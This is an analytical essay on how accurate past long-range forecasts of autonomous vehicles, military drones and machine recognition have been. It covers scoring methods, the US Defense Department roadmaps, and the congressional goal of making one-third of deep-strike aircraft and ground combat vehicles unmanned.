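# How accurate long-range forecasts of autonomous vehicles and machine recognition have been

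## What the forecasts claim and how they are scored

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck, aircraft or ship that does some or all of its work without a crew. Machine recognition is the related task of using a computer to identify what a camera, radar or microphone has picked up, such as a pedestrian, a tank or a spoken word. Since the 1980s, defence ministries, carmakers and technology firms have published dates by which one or the other would be ready, sometimes decades ahead. Many of those dates have passed, so we can now compare them with what happened.

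The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern technology forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. The RAND Corporation, which began as an adviser to the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of the answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Other forecasters extend past trends, build models or write scenarios. The council's definition of a forecast covers the invention of a machine or process, its timing, its performance and how fast it spreads. A machine's invention and its widespread use can be decades apart.

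### Forecasts, targets and roadmaps

A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, while a target is what someone wants to happen. The statisticians Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos stress the difference in *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of their online OTexts textbook, because businesses often confuse the two. A roadmap is a dated plan that usually mixes them. Some entries describe funded programmes and others are hopes, and the chart may not show which are which.

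A missed target may reveal little about how well officials judged the technology. Suppose a ministry announces that driverless trucks will carry a quarter of its freight by a certain year, and the share turns out to be 5%. That would be a large error for a forecast, but the officials may have expected 5% all along and named a quarter to win a budget or push their contractors. A ministry can also reach its target because it spent whatever the target required. If targets tend to be ambitious, pooling them with forecasts will make forecasters look more optimistic than they were.

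The targets should still be scored, because investors and planners act on published dates without asking whether they are targets or predictions. The National Research Council argues that accuracy is the wrong test, and that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. That is a reasonable aim, but applying this test to an old forecast requires knowing what the decision-makers would have done otherwise, whereas an outsider can at least check accuracy.

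Even a genuine forecast may need editing before anyone can score it. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory collected predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. Many were conditional, with phrases such as "if research makes enough progress". Kott and Perconti removed the conditions and scored a plain statement that the technology would be available by 2020. They also had to decide what each forecaster meant by a "technology", which could be a component, a complete system in the hands of its users, or a capability that various systems could provide. They and their judges assumed throughout that it meant a system, and they list this guesswork among the limits of their study.

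### The SAE levels and the operational design domain

Recent claims about cars mostly use the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE first issued the scale in 2014, so anyone scoring an older forecast has to translate it into the scale's terms. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides the work between human and machine as follows.

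| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives | – |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, not both | Does the rest and supervises | Stated conditions |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Stated conditions |
| 3 | Does all the driving | Takes over when the system asks or the vehicle fails | Stated conditions |
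| 4 | Does all the driving and brings the car to safety if something fails | Nothing; is a passenger | Stated conditions |
| 5 | The same as level 4 | Nothing; is a passenger | None, wherever a typically skilled driver could go |

The stated conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, light, speeds and places the makers designed the system for. Level 5 is the only level of automation without such a domain. A level 5 car would still stop in a white-out snowstorm, because a human driver would have to stop too.

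A forecast of "level 4 by 2020" contains almost no information unless the domain is known. SAE International points out that driverless airport shuttles have met the definition of level 4 for decades, because they run on a fixed course behind barriers. A level 3 system that works on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is technically harder to build than such a shuttle. SAE explicitly states in the standard that the levels do not rank systems by sophistication or order of arrival, although the numbering may suggest that level 3 will come first and level 4 a few years later.

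The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it intends the finished feature to do, so no one can measure the level. A prototype designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. A firm could therefore announce a level 4 car by its promised date, and be correct under the standard, without having carried any passengers unsupervised.

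A resolution criterion is the observable fact that decides whether a forecast came true, and the automation level is a poor one. Better criteria are whether there was a person in the driver's seat, whether the public could ride, and on which streets. Remote staff complicate the scoring. A level 4 vehicle with no driver on board can still receive remote assistance, such as advice on how to get past a blocked lane. But if the system relies on a remote person to take over the driving when it fails, the standard classes it as level 3, even though the driver's seat is also empty. Many forecasts use the words "autonomous" and "self-driving", which the standard avoids because people use them for several different arrangements.

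### Scales for military systems and for recognition

US defence roadmaps graded unmanned aircraft by Autonomous Control Level (ACL), a scale from 1 to 10 based on how much the aircraft decide for themselves. At level 1, a person guides the aircraft remotely. Around the middle of the scale, the aircraft replans its own route in flight. Further up, several aircraft coordinate among themselves, and at level 10 swarms are fully autonomous.

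Engineers use a separate scale, the Technology Readiness Level (TRL), to grade how finished a system is, from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At levels 6 and 7, they have shown a prototype working, first in a relevant environment and then in an operational one. At level 8, the actual system is complete and has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked successfully in real missions. TRL is independent of ACL. A remotely piloted aircraft with years of service is at ACL 1 and TRL 9, while a fully autonomous swarm that exists only as a laboratory experiment would have the highest ACL and a low TRL. If a roadmap gives a date for an ACL but no TRL, readers can't tell whether the date is for a trial or for a squadron in service.

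Claims about recognition also fall into levels. Detecting an object means noticing that something of interest is there. Classifying it means saying what kind of thing it is, such as a tank rather than a truck. Identifying it means naming the exact type, such as a particular model of tank, or in some uses the individual, such as a particular person's face. Usage varies, and some engineers add a step called recognition between detection and identification. Each step needs more detail than the one before, so software that detects vehicles well may still be useless for deciding whose they are. The military calls the whole task automatic target recognition, or ATR.

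A detector's detection rate is the share of real targets it finds. Its false-alarm rate is how often it reports a target where there is none, commonly per image, per hour or per square kilometre. Designers can nearly always raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but this also raises the false-alarm rate. A hypothetical detector might find 90% of vehicles and give one false alarm per square kilometre. Over 100 square kilometres containing ten vehicles, it would report nine real vehicles and about a hundred that do not exist. A press release could truthfully cite the 90%, even though an operator would stop using the detector. A forecast that machines will "reliably recognise targets" by some year therefore needs both rates, the step on the ladder, and something like an operational design domain that covers the terrain, the weather and whether the enemy is hiding.

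### The scoring rules

The simplest score is the error in years. Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, used it in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She subtracts the forecast date from the date of the event, so a technology forecast for 1990 that emerged in 1987 has an error of −3 years. A positive error is optimistic, since the event came later than forecast, and a negative error is pessimistic. She also takes the absolute value, 3 in this case. Both measures are necessary because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a signed average. If one forecast is ten years too early and another is ten years too late, their average signed error is zero, which shows no lean in either direction, but their average absolute error is ten years.

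If an event has still not happened, a forecast's error in years can only be given as a minimum. This measure also doesn't account for the horizon, which is the number of years between the forecast and the predicted date. An error of three years is poor for a forecast made five years ahead but quite good for one made thirty years ahead.

Under a second rule, a forecast is a hit if the event falls within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 for 2000, the window runs from 1997 to 2003. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-wrote, used this rule before he adopted it in his own work. When the forecaster gave a range of dates, Mullins uses that range instead. The 30% figure is a convention. It seems a fair allowance, but it has the odd effect that a forecast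 that misses the date by several years can count as a hit if it was made early enough, while a later forecast of the same date counts as a miss.

Kott and Perconti use a readiness test instead of a time window. They count a forecast for 2020 as entirely true if, by the end of 2020, in any technologically developed country, a prototype had reached TRL 8 or the system was on sale or in operational use, even experimentally. They chose TRL 8 over TRL 9 because real missions depend on whether there is a war, and they wanted to score engineers' progress separately from politicians' decisions. That choice makes sense for weapons but would be generous for a taxi service, because the forecasts were in large part about getting from a vehicle that passes its tests to a business that carries the public. The test also cannot identify forecasts that were too pessimistic. A forecast passes even if the system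 arrived fifteen years early, whereas the 30% rule would count it as a miss.

Some scorers give partial credit, since it seems harsh to mark a forecast false when it predicted that a machine would do two things and the machine does one. Kott and Perconti let their judges choose between 0 for not true at all, 0.20–0.25 for somewhat true, 0.50 for half true, 0.75–0.80 for mostly true and 1 for entirely true, though most verdicts were 0 or 1. In an older scheme, from a 2002 study by Richard Albright that Open Philanthropy describes, eight experts graded predictions from "Bingo" down to "What?", with a middle grade of "Not Yet" for things that might still happen. "Not Yet" suits open cases, but it also makes it easy to avoid marking a forecast wrong after its date has passed, which a scorer interested in timing should do.

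All of these rules treat a forecast as a bare date. When the forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Some papers add the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every figure. A score above 0.25 is worse than the forecaster would have got by answering 50% every time.

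Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so the best policy is to report the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

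### One invented example

Imagine that a carmaker forecast a driverless taxi for 2017 and that it arrived in 2020. All the dates in this example are invented.

The error is +3 years regardless of when the carmaker made the forecast, but the result under the 30% rule depends on that date. A forecast made in 2012 has a horizon of five years and a window of 1.5 years, so the event had to happen by the middle of 2018, and the forecast is a miss. The same forecast made in 2000 has a horizon of 17 years and a window of 5.1 years, which extends into early 2022, so it is a hit. The result changes at a horizon of ten years, where the window is exactly three years.

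"Arrived" has not yet been defined. Suppose the firm demonstrated a car in 2016 and opened its first paid service in 2020, but the service was still a novelty in a few cities at the end of 2025.

| What "arrives" means | Invented date | Error in years | Forecast made in 2012 | Forecast made in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | 2016 | −1 | Hit | Hit |
| A first paying service | 2020 | +3 | Miss | Hit |
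| Wide use | Not by the end of 2025 | At least +9 | Miss | Miss |

On the first reading, the carmaker's forecast was a year too cautious, and on the last it was far too optimistic. The result of the readiness test would depend on whether the car in the 2016 demonstration was a finished system that had passed its tests. If it was, the forecast for 2017 was entirely true, even though no one could buy a ride until three years later. A judge who gives partial credit might score the forecast 0.5.

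Forecasts given as probabilities are scored differently. An engineer who in 2012 gave an 80% chance of a paid service by the end of 2017 has a Brier score of 0.64, and a colleague who gave 30% has 0.09, though both might have named 2017 if asked for a target year.

How the scorer interprets a forecast matters more here than which scoring rule they use, and the interpretation is what the original wording most often leaves open. Mullins faces the same problem with flying cars. She counts a forecast that they would exist by 2010 as fulfilled, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then as still unfulfilled.

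### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study at Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and was discouraged. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) gives seven reasons, four of which bear most directly on vehicles and machine recognition.

The first difficulty is vague wording. A 1964 forecast promised "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that passes IQ tests and can do nothing else. Another 1964 forecast had soldiers carrying a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although, as Mullins notes, the bazooka dates from 1942. Her researchers charitably concluded that they had probably misunderstood the forecast. A score can therefore depend heavily on how the scorer reads the forecast.

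Long-range forecasters mostly gave no numerical probabilities, or used words like "likely" and "possibly", which readers interpret in very different ways. A forecaster who is right half the time was well calibrated if she gave each prediction a 50% probability, but badly overconfident if she gave each 90%. Nobody can compute a Brier score without these probabilities, so the retrospective studies use windows and readiness tests instead.

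Muehlhauser's third complaint is the lack of a baseline. A forecaster can get a high hit rate by making only easy predictions, so a hit rate means little unless it is compared with what a crude method would have achieved on the same questions, such as extending a straight line through past data or polling educated people. When a question has fixed answers, random guessing can serve as the baseline, with a one in two chance of being right for yes or no and one in three for "rise, fall or stay the same". An open question such as "when will cars drive themselves?" has no such odds. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both constructed a random guess to compare against, but Muehlhauser does not find either convincing. Sceptics' forecasts need a baseline too. Someone who predicts every January that driverless taxis will not arrive that year will be right every year until they arrive, without having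 shown any foresight.

Finally, forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. In most of the exercises Muehlhauser examined, nobody had made concrete plans to check the forecasts, and as far as he could tell, no one connected with even the most prominent studies ever went back to check them. Forecasters also rarely competed on the same questions, so a careful one had no way to stand out from a careless one. Muehlhauser was writing about research studies, but incentives probably affect chief executives and programme offices more strongly and push them towards optimistic dates, because they get attention and money when they announce the date.

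His remaining reasons are that the facts needed to check a forecast may no longer exist, that few studies could show why one method beat another, and that past exercises may not resemble the forecasts a reader cares about today. He thinks the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock comes closest to avoiding these faults. Tetlock asked experts precise political and economic questions with fixed answers and recorded their probabilities, but most of the forecasts he could score in his 2005 book looked no more than five years ahead.

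## How US defence roadmaps put dates on autonomy

The US Department of Defense published its first roadmap for unmanned aircraft in 2001 and seven more editions by 2018, each covering the next 25 years. The early editions are especially useful because they give the reasoning behind their dates, so we can check that reasoning as well as the results.

### Eight editions

The Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote the first edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001). It covered 25 years because the military usually took 15 years to turn a laboratory demonstration into equipment in the field, and about ten more to develop that equipment into its final version. The roadmap projected trends in engines, sensors, data links and computing, and marked when each technology might be ready for aircraft in service or on order. It is the closest in the series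 to a plain forecast, because it was presented as descriptive rather than prescriptive and as committing nobody to a programme.

The second edition, the Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), keeps the projected trends but adds 49 goals, which the department wanted readers to treat as "directive". Ten of the goals have a due date and an office responsible for meeting it. E. C. Aldridge, the department's under secretary for acquisition, signed the document, and Nextgov's *Pentagon draws up UAV road map* (2003) covered its public release the following March. The summary sets the limit for serious accidents among the larger aircraft at fewer than 20 per 100,000 flight hours by fiscal 2009, but the chapter on reliability sets it at 25.

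A planning task force for unmanned aircraft wrote the third roadmap, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005), according to Defense Industry Daily's *USA’s Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap, 2005-2030*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* reported its forecast that robotic aircraft would carry cargo, strike at long range and even fight other aircraft. The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap* for 2007–2032, was the first to also cover ground and sea vehicles.

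Grabowski and Rajkowski, two researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, read more than 100 official documents to see what officials expected of autonomy. Their paper, *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (2013), found that the 2009 roadmap was mainly about the vehicles and mentioned autonomy only as a general quality that future vehicles would have more of. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) made the first serious attempt to define autonomy. It distinguished automatic systems, which follow a plan that people have given them, from autonomous ones, which direct themselves towards a goal. Most unmanned vehicles in service at the time were automatic by this definition.

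The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) divides its chapter on autonomy into broad periods. In the 2017–2042 edition, autonomy grows in stages, according to Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems*.

| Edition | Who wrote or approved it | What it claimed about autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2025 | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Air Force to demonstrate ACL 6 by 2007 and ACL 8 by 2013; Navy to demonstrate ACL 7 by 2008 |
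| 2002–2027 | The same office, acquisition branch | Ten ACL steps on a chart running to 2025; formation flight in 2003; joint attacks by several aircraft in 2007–08 |
| 2005–2030 | Planning task force in the same office | Robotic airlift, long-range strike and air combat |
| 2007–2032 | Office of the Secretary of Defense | One plan for air, ground and sea vehicles |
| FY2009–2034 | Department of Defense | More autonomy as a general quality of vehicles |
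| FY2011–2036 | Under secretary for acquisition | A definition of autonomy; one operator for several vehicles |
| FY2013–2038 | Frank Kendall, under secretary for acquisition | Three periods: 2013–2017, 2017–2022 and "beyond 2020" |
| 2017–2042 | Department of Defense | Stages from collision avoidance to drone swarms |

### From a ten-step scale to a date

The early editions base their dates for autonomy on the ACL scale, which the Air Force Research Laboratory devised around 2000 because the Pentagon wanted a way to measure progress. Levels 1 to 4 describe a single aircraft. It is guided remotely at level 1, monitors its own condition at level 2, adapts to failures and flight conditions at level 3, and replans its route at level 4. Levels 5 to 10 describe groups. Aircraft coordinate at level 5, change their tactics together at level 6, and pursue tactical goals as a group at level 7. Control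 is distributed among them at level 8, the group has strategic goals at level 9, and level 10 covers swarms.

The Department of Defense then placed real aircraft on the scale. The first edition put Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance aircraft, between levels 2 and 3. The 2002 edition charts the ten levels against the years from 1955 to 2025. It plots Pioneer, Predator and Global Hawk, followed by three combat aircraft that were still in development. The chart's title describes this as a trend, and swarms are further up the scale.

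According to the first edition, the Air Force planned to demonstrate level 6 by 2007 and level 8 by 2013, or one level every three years. At that pace, it would reach level 10 in 2019. Extending a line from Global Hawk, at about level 2.5 in 2000, through the Navy's goal of level 7 by 2008 gives level 10 in 2013. These dates are extrapolations, not official forecasts, but they show how the chart can be used to estimate when future abilities will arrive.

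The planners expected autonomy to keep increasing because they regarded processing power on board the aircraft as the key to it, and they expected commercial chipmakers to supply that power. Moore's law, an observation by Intel's Gordon Moore about the number of transistors on a chip, had held up well for 35 years. The planners extrapolated from it, assuming that processor speed would double every 18 months. In 2001 they expected processors of one terahertz, or 1,000 gigahertz, to be on sale by 2013, but the next edition changed the date to 2015–2020.

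Planners at the Department of Defense set dates for military capabilities by estimating the processor speed a task would need and finding the year when a trend line reached it. Their 2002 roadmap gives the example of finding sea mines in the surf from a drone's video. The planners believed that a computer could already do this in under 20 minutes. Doing it in real time would take a processor of about 1.8 terahertz, which the trend line reached in 2016. The Navy planned to bring a new unmanned combat aircraft into service that year, so the planners thought it reasonable to expect the aircraft to map mines in real time. They plotted each such date as the middle of a five-year window.

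The 14 years from 2002 to 2016 contain a little over nine doublings, which would make a computer about 650 times faster and cut the example's 20 minutes to about two seconds. The same speedup implies a starting speed of 2.8 gigahertz, roughly that of the fastest desktop chips in 2002.

The 2005 edition extended the comparison to the human brain and made a computer with the brain's speed and memory a milestone for future aircraft. The best-known such estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1998. He estimated the computing needed to imitate the retina's image processing, scaled it up to the size of the whole brain, and got about 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected affordable computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. A planner who accepts such a figure can date human-level hardware the same way as mine mapping.

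### Where the inference is weak

The ACL numbers are ranks. Level 6 is above level 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 9 to 10, so a straight line through the levels depends on how the laboratory divided them. If it had treated levels 5, 6 and 7, which all concern groups using tactics, as a single level, the scale would have eight levels, and the Air Force's two goals would sit at levels 5 and 6, six years apart. A straight line through those goals would reach fully autonomous swarms in 2025 instead of 2019, without any change in engineers' opinions about the aircraft.

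Some of the points on the chart were also plans. Three of the six aircraft were development projects, and the levels the services meant to demonstrate by 2007, 2008 and 2013 were targets. Drawing a line through ambitious targets makes them look on trend. A sound extrapolation would have used only aircraft that had flown and shown the ability in question, which in 2001 would have left a few points near the bottom of the scale.

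The forecast for processor speed also failed, even though processor speed is a measurable quantity with a long record. Clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat, and the fastest desktop processors still run at around 6 gigahertz. The error on the 2013 forecast is therefore at least +13 years, with a horizon of 12. The same pages also contain a pessimistic error. The planners believed that transistors could not shrink below 0.1 micron and that the industry would hit this limit in 2015–2020, but chipmakers were selling processors made with a 0.09-micron process by 2004. They kept fitting more transistors onto chips and used them to do many calculations at once, so total computing power continued to grow after clock speeds levelled off.

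The larger problem is using computing power to predict what software will be able to do. This is defensible in the mine example, because a program already does the task in 20 minutes and a faster computer will run it in less time. But in 2002 no program, however slow, could set strategic goals for a group of combat aircraft, so a faster chip would not have provided that ability. The comparison with the brain has the same problem, because a computer can match the brain's speed without anyone knowing how to program it to do what a brain does.

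The planners were right that computing power would matter a great deal. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, improved enormously in the 2010s partly because researchers could train them on much faster hardware. This supports a general expectation that more computing will help, but planners can't use that expectation to work out which year a given ability will arrive.

In the first edition, the Department of Defense listed nearly 70 research projects on unmanned aircraft, worth $1.24 billion in total. Only 1% of the money was for information processing, and all of that went to a single project on video surveillance. The planners said the share was small because commercial firms dominated the field. The list also includes three projects with "autonomy" or "autonomous" in their names, filed under aircraft, but together they made up less than 9% of the total, at about $106 million.

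### Three claims across the editions

Swarms, cooperation between vehicles and flight among other air traffic appear repeatedly in the roadmaps, and the early roadmaps give the firmest dates for all three.

The most concrete timetable for swarms came from the US Navy, which was working on its own roadmap in the mid-2000s. Helmut Portmann, who led a Navy project on common controls, told Flight International that the Navy would develop shared communications between mid-2005 and mid-2009 and shared control systems by early 2008. It would merge the systems for land, sea and air vehicles by 2012, and deploy integrated autonomous swarms of all three after 2015. For scoring purposes, "after 2015" is only a lower limit, since a swarm deployed in 2040 would also satisfy it.

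By 2009 the Air Force was calling swarming a near-term concept, but it meant a more modest kind of swarm. In the passage that Grabowski and Rajkowski quote from its plan, the aircraft are "partially autonomous" and a single operator monitors them. This is a long way from level 10, so the two documents' dates for a "swarm" refer to different capabilities.

The roadmaps at first made very specific promises about cooperation between unmanned aircraft. In its 2002 roadmap, the Department of Defense expected two X-45 test aircraft to fly in formation in the summer of 2003, and unmanned helicopters to work together to find, identify and attack targets in 2007–08. The first edition had also suggested that one crew would control several aircraft "in the mid term". In 2013 Grabowski and Rajkowski noted that a single Predator still needed four operators.

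Flying drones among other air traffic depended partly on regulatory approval. In 2002 a military drone needed a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly in civil airspace, which could take up to 60 days to obtain. The Department of Defense aimed to coordinate a rule change by fiscal 2004 so that qualifying drones could file an ordinary military flight plan. A decade later, the department still wrote that it needed to develop requirements and standards, and it devoted a separate section to how drones would sense and avoid other aircraft. The certificates remained in use into the 2020s.

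| Claim | 2001–2005 | 2009–2014 | 2017–2042 edition | What happened to the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarms | Top of a chart ending in 2025; Navy: after 2015 | Air Force: "near-term", partly autonomous, one operator | Final stage, with no year in Route Fifty's account | Became vaguer, and the meaning of "swarm" changed |
| Cooperation between vehicles | Formation flight in 2003; joint attacks in 2007–08 | One operator for several vehicles; broad periods for autonomy in general | "Robotic wingmen" as a middle stage | Gave way to periods, then to stages |
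| Flight among other air traffic | Rule change due by fiscal 2004 | Standards still to come | Collision avoidance as an early stage | Passed, and the claim became continuing work |

The periods in the FY2013–2038 edition also overlap. The middle term lasts until 2022, while the long term starts after 2020, so an ability that appeared in 2021 would fit either period. In *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*, Dyke Weatherington, a senior official behind several of the roadmaps, told Gilmore that the roadmap projected more autonomy and that research "may one day" produce unmanned systems that think, but he did not give a year.

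If the planners had learned that they couldn't date these abilities, a sequence without years was a more accurate statement of what they knew, so it would be unfair to treat the vagueness only as evasion. But outsiders can no longer check the sequence, and a programme manager who needs to know when to expect a swarm learns very little from it.

### Why the Defense Science Board wanted to drop the levels

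In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, criticised the idea behind the ACL chart. Its task force report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, reviewed many official studies on levels of autonomy and found them counter-productive, mainly because they focus designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. The report also denied that machine intelligence comes in separate levels and that a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission.

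A drone that loses its radio link, for example, may fly home and land without help, although a minute earlier a person was steering it by hand and would have chosen any target. A single number for its autonomy would be wrong for at least part of the flight. The task force proposed that designers instead list the decisions in a mission and assign each to a person or to the computer, with assignments that could change between phases of the mission and between ranks in the chain of command.

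This also undermines the forecasts. If autonomy can't be measured on a single scale, a trend line can't predict when drones will reach a given level of it. A forecaster can still ask separately when drones will land themselves and when one operator will supervise ten of them.

The task force concluded that adoption was slow because the military was underusing the autonomy it already had. It listed automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points, path planning and automatic return after a lost link as proven but underused abilities. The 2002 roadmap had praised Global Hawk for operating by itself from take-off to the end of its landing run, so at least one of these abilities had been available for ten years.

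The Defense Science Board blamed poor design and weak coordination of research between the services. The wars of the 2000s had also pushed unmanned systems into use before the military had enough training, support or settled ideas about how to use them, and operators did not trust the machines to behave as intended. The early roadmaps' method did not account for these problems. They matched the year a technology was expected to become available to an aircraft programme, as if the services would use whatever was ready, so even a perfect forecast of the technology would have given dates that were too early for its use.

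Drones were nonetheless a great success in those wars, and the early roadmaps clearly underestimated how many the services would buy. In 2001 the Pentagon had 90 unmanned aircraft and expected 290 by 2010, and a year later it expected the number to quadruple. The Congressional Research Service counted nearly 7,500 in 2010, though the counts are not quite comparable because more than 5,000 of these were Ravens, small aircraft that a soldier launches by hand. Sigala (2019), in *United States Air Force Applications of Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, wrote that pilots on the ground still controlled most military drones, with little autonomy on board. He also complained that the roadmaps did not explain how the services could put autonomy to practical use.

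### Demonstrations, Replicator and Ukraine

The forecasts for cooperation look much more accurate if a demonstration is enough to fulfil them. Two X-45s flew together under one controller in August 2004, about a year later than planned. In February 2005, a pair of them determined together which was better placed to attack a simulated target, and a person on the ground approved the attack. This was arguably level 6, at which the group changes its tactics, two years before the Air Force's goal. But the programme ended without an aircraft in service, and the Army's unmanned helicopter, which was supposed to demonstrate joint attacks in 2007–08, lost its funding in 2004.

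The forecast for swarms had a similar result. In October 2016 three Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, which flew in formation and adjusted when some dropped out. The demonstration fits the Navy's date of "after 2015", but the swarm included no land or sea vehicles and nobody deployed it. According to the 2017–2042 roadmap, as quoted by Route Fifty, the department had no weapon that could search for, select and attack targets without a human operator's input.

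The Replicator initiative was the Pentagon's most prominent attempt to deploy such systems quickly. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023, with the target of fielding several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, a far shorter horizon than in any roadmap. When the deadline passed in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. The Pentagon moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command.

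Replicator's numerical goal counted drones regardless of how autonomous they were. One of the systems chosen, the Switchblade 600, is a small drone that carries a warhead and waits over an area until its operator picks a target. A thousand Switchblades, each with its own operator, would have counted towards the goal despite ranking near the bottom of the ACL scale. The Pentagon used separate contracts, announced only in November 2024, to buy the software for coordinating different drones. The number of drones bought would also be a poor measure of autonomy for the Drone Dominance programme, under which the Pentagon set out in late 2025 to buy tens and later hundreds of thousands of attack drones. The Air Force's new unmanned aircraft, which are meant to accompany crewed fighters, are closer to the roadmaps' idea of cooperation. The first prototypes flew in August and October 2025, about 18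 years after the joint attacks planned for 2007–08.

The war in Ukraine shows most clearly that drones can be used in huge numbers without much autonomy. Ukrainian officials have reported annual production in the millions since 2024. Most of the attack drones are small aircraft steered by a pilot who wears a video headset and controls the drone by radio or optical fibre. When Ukraine struck Russian airbases in June 2025, it used 117 remotely piloted drones attacking at about the same time, rather than an autonomous swarm. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that a corresponding number of operators had taken part.

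Autonomy has entered the war in narrower ways. Jamming often breaks the radio link in the last few hundred metres, so both sides use software that keeps a drone on course towards a target its pilot has chosen. Some drones also cooperate. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. A typical group was one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, which determined among themselves when each would strike after people had selected the target area. This is at least level 5 on the old scale, which the US programmes of the 2000s never brought into regular combat use. But the group has only three drones and people choose where it attacks, whereas the fully autonomous swarms at the top of the Pentagon's chart were supposed to need neither a pilot nor such instructions.

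## The target of one-third unmanned vehicles by 2010 and 2015

In October 2000, six months before the Pentagon published the first of its roadmaps, the US Congress set goals in law for one-third of the military's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and one-third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. Both dates passed without the services fielding any vehicle that would have counted.

### What Congress enacted

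John Warner, a former Navy secretary who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed the target. At a budget hearing reported by Inside Defense, he told the defense secretary, William Cohen, that he wanted unmanned systems to replace one-third of tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles within ten years. He soon limited the aircraft target to those that strike deep inside enemy territory and extended the deadline for ground vehicles to 2015. Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000) describes his reasoning. Warner compared American deaths in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam with the absence of combat deaths in Kosovo, and concluded that the country would never again accept losses on the scale of those earlier wars.

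Section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106–398*, makes it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field enough "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" to meet the one-third targets for 2010 and 2015. Congress reserved $100 million of the budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, for demonstrations. It also asked the defence secretary for schedules and for cost estimates up to 2030, but set no penalty for missing either date.

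The definitions at the end of the section make the target much smaller than it sounds. They defined the deep-strike fleet as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft able to get through working air defences. The Air Force had 21 B-2s and roughly 50 F-117s, so about 36 unmanned aircraft would have made up a third of the combined fleet. The ground target covered only combat vehicles the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems, a programme for a new family of vehicles that had barely begun. In a study it started in December 1999, the Army Science Board expected a decision on full development in 2005–2006 and a force that might be able to fight from 2015. The Army could therefore have met the ground target with its first few units if a third of their vehicles had no crew.

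Later accounts often left out these limits. FedScoop, two decades later, described the goal as driverless vehicles making up 30% of all Army vehicles, a category that would include every supply truck.

Congress also did not require autonomy. A remotely controlled vehicle qualified as long as the services could deploy it, give it a new task, recover it and send it out again. A tank driven remotely by a soldier would have counted, but a cruise missile or a drone that explodes on its target would not have, even if it steered itself.

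### The forecasts behind the wish

Warner was fairly open that the shares and dates were a target. Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*, reports that he admitted the services would be starting from scratch but thought that "laying down a marker" would push them. *Senators Love Robots* (2006) reports that nobody expected the goal to be met literally, and quotes a contemporary verdict that Warner had fired a shotgun into the heavens and got everybody's attention.

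Some real forecasts lay behind the target, however, including Warner's prediction about casualties. Read literally, his prediction has held, since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan killed about 7,000 American service members, far fewer than Korea or Vietnam. But the United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan for years with crewed vehicles, so the fear of casualties did not force the change he argued for.

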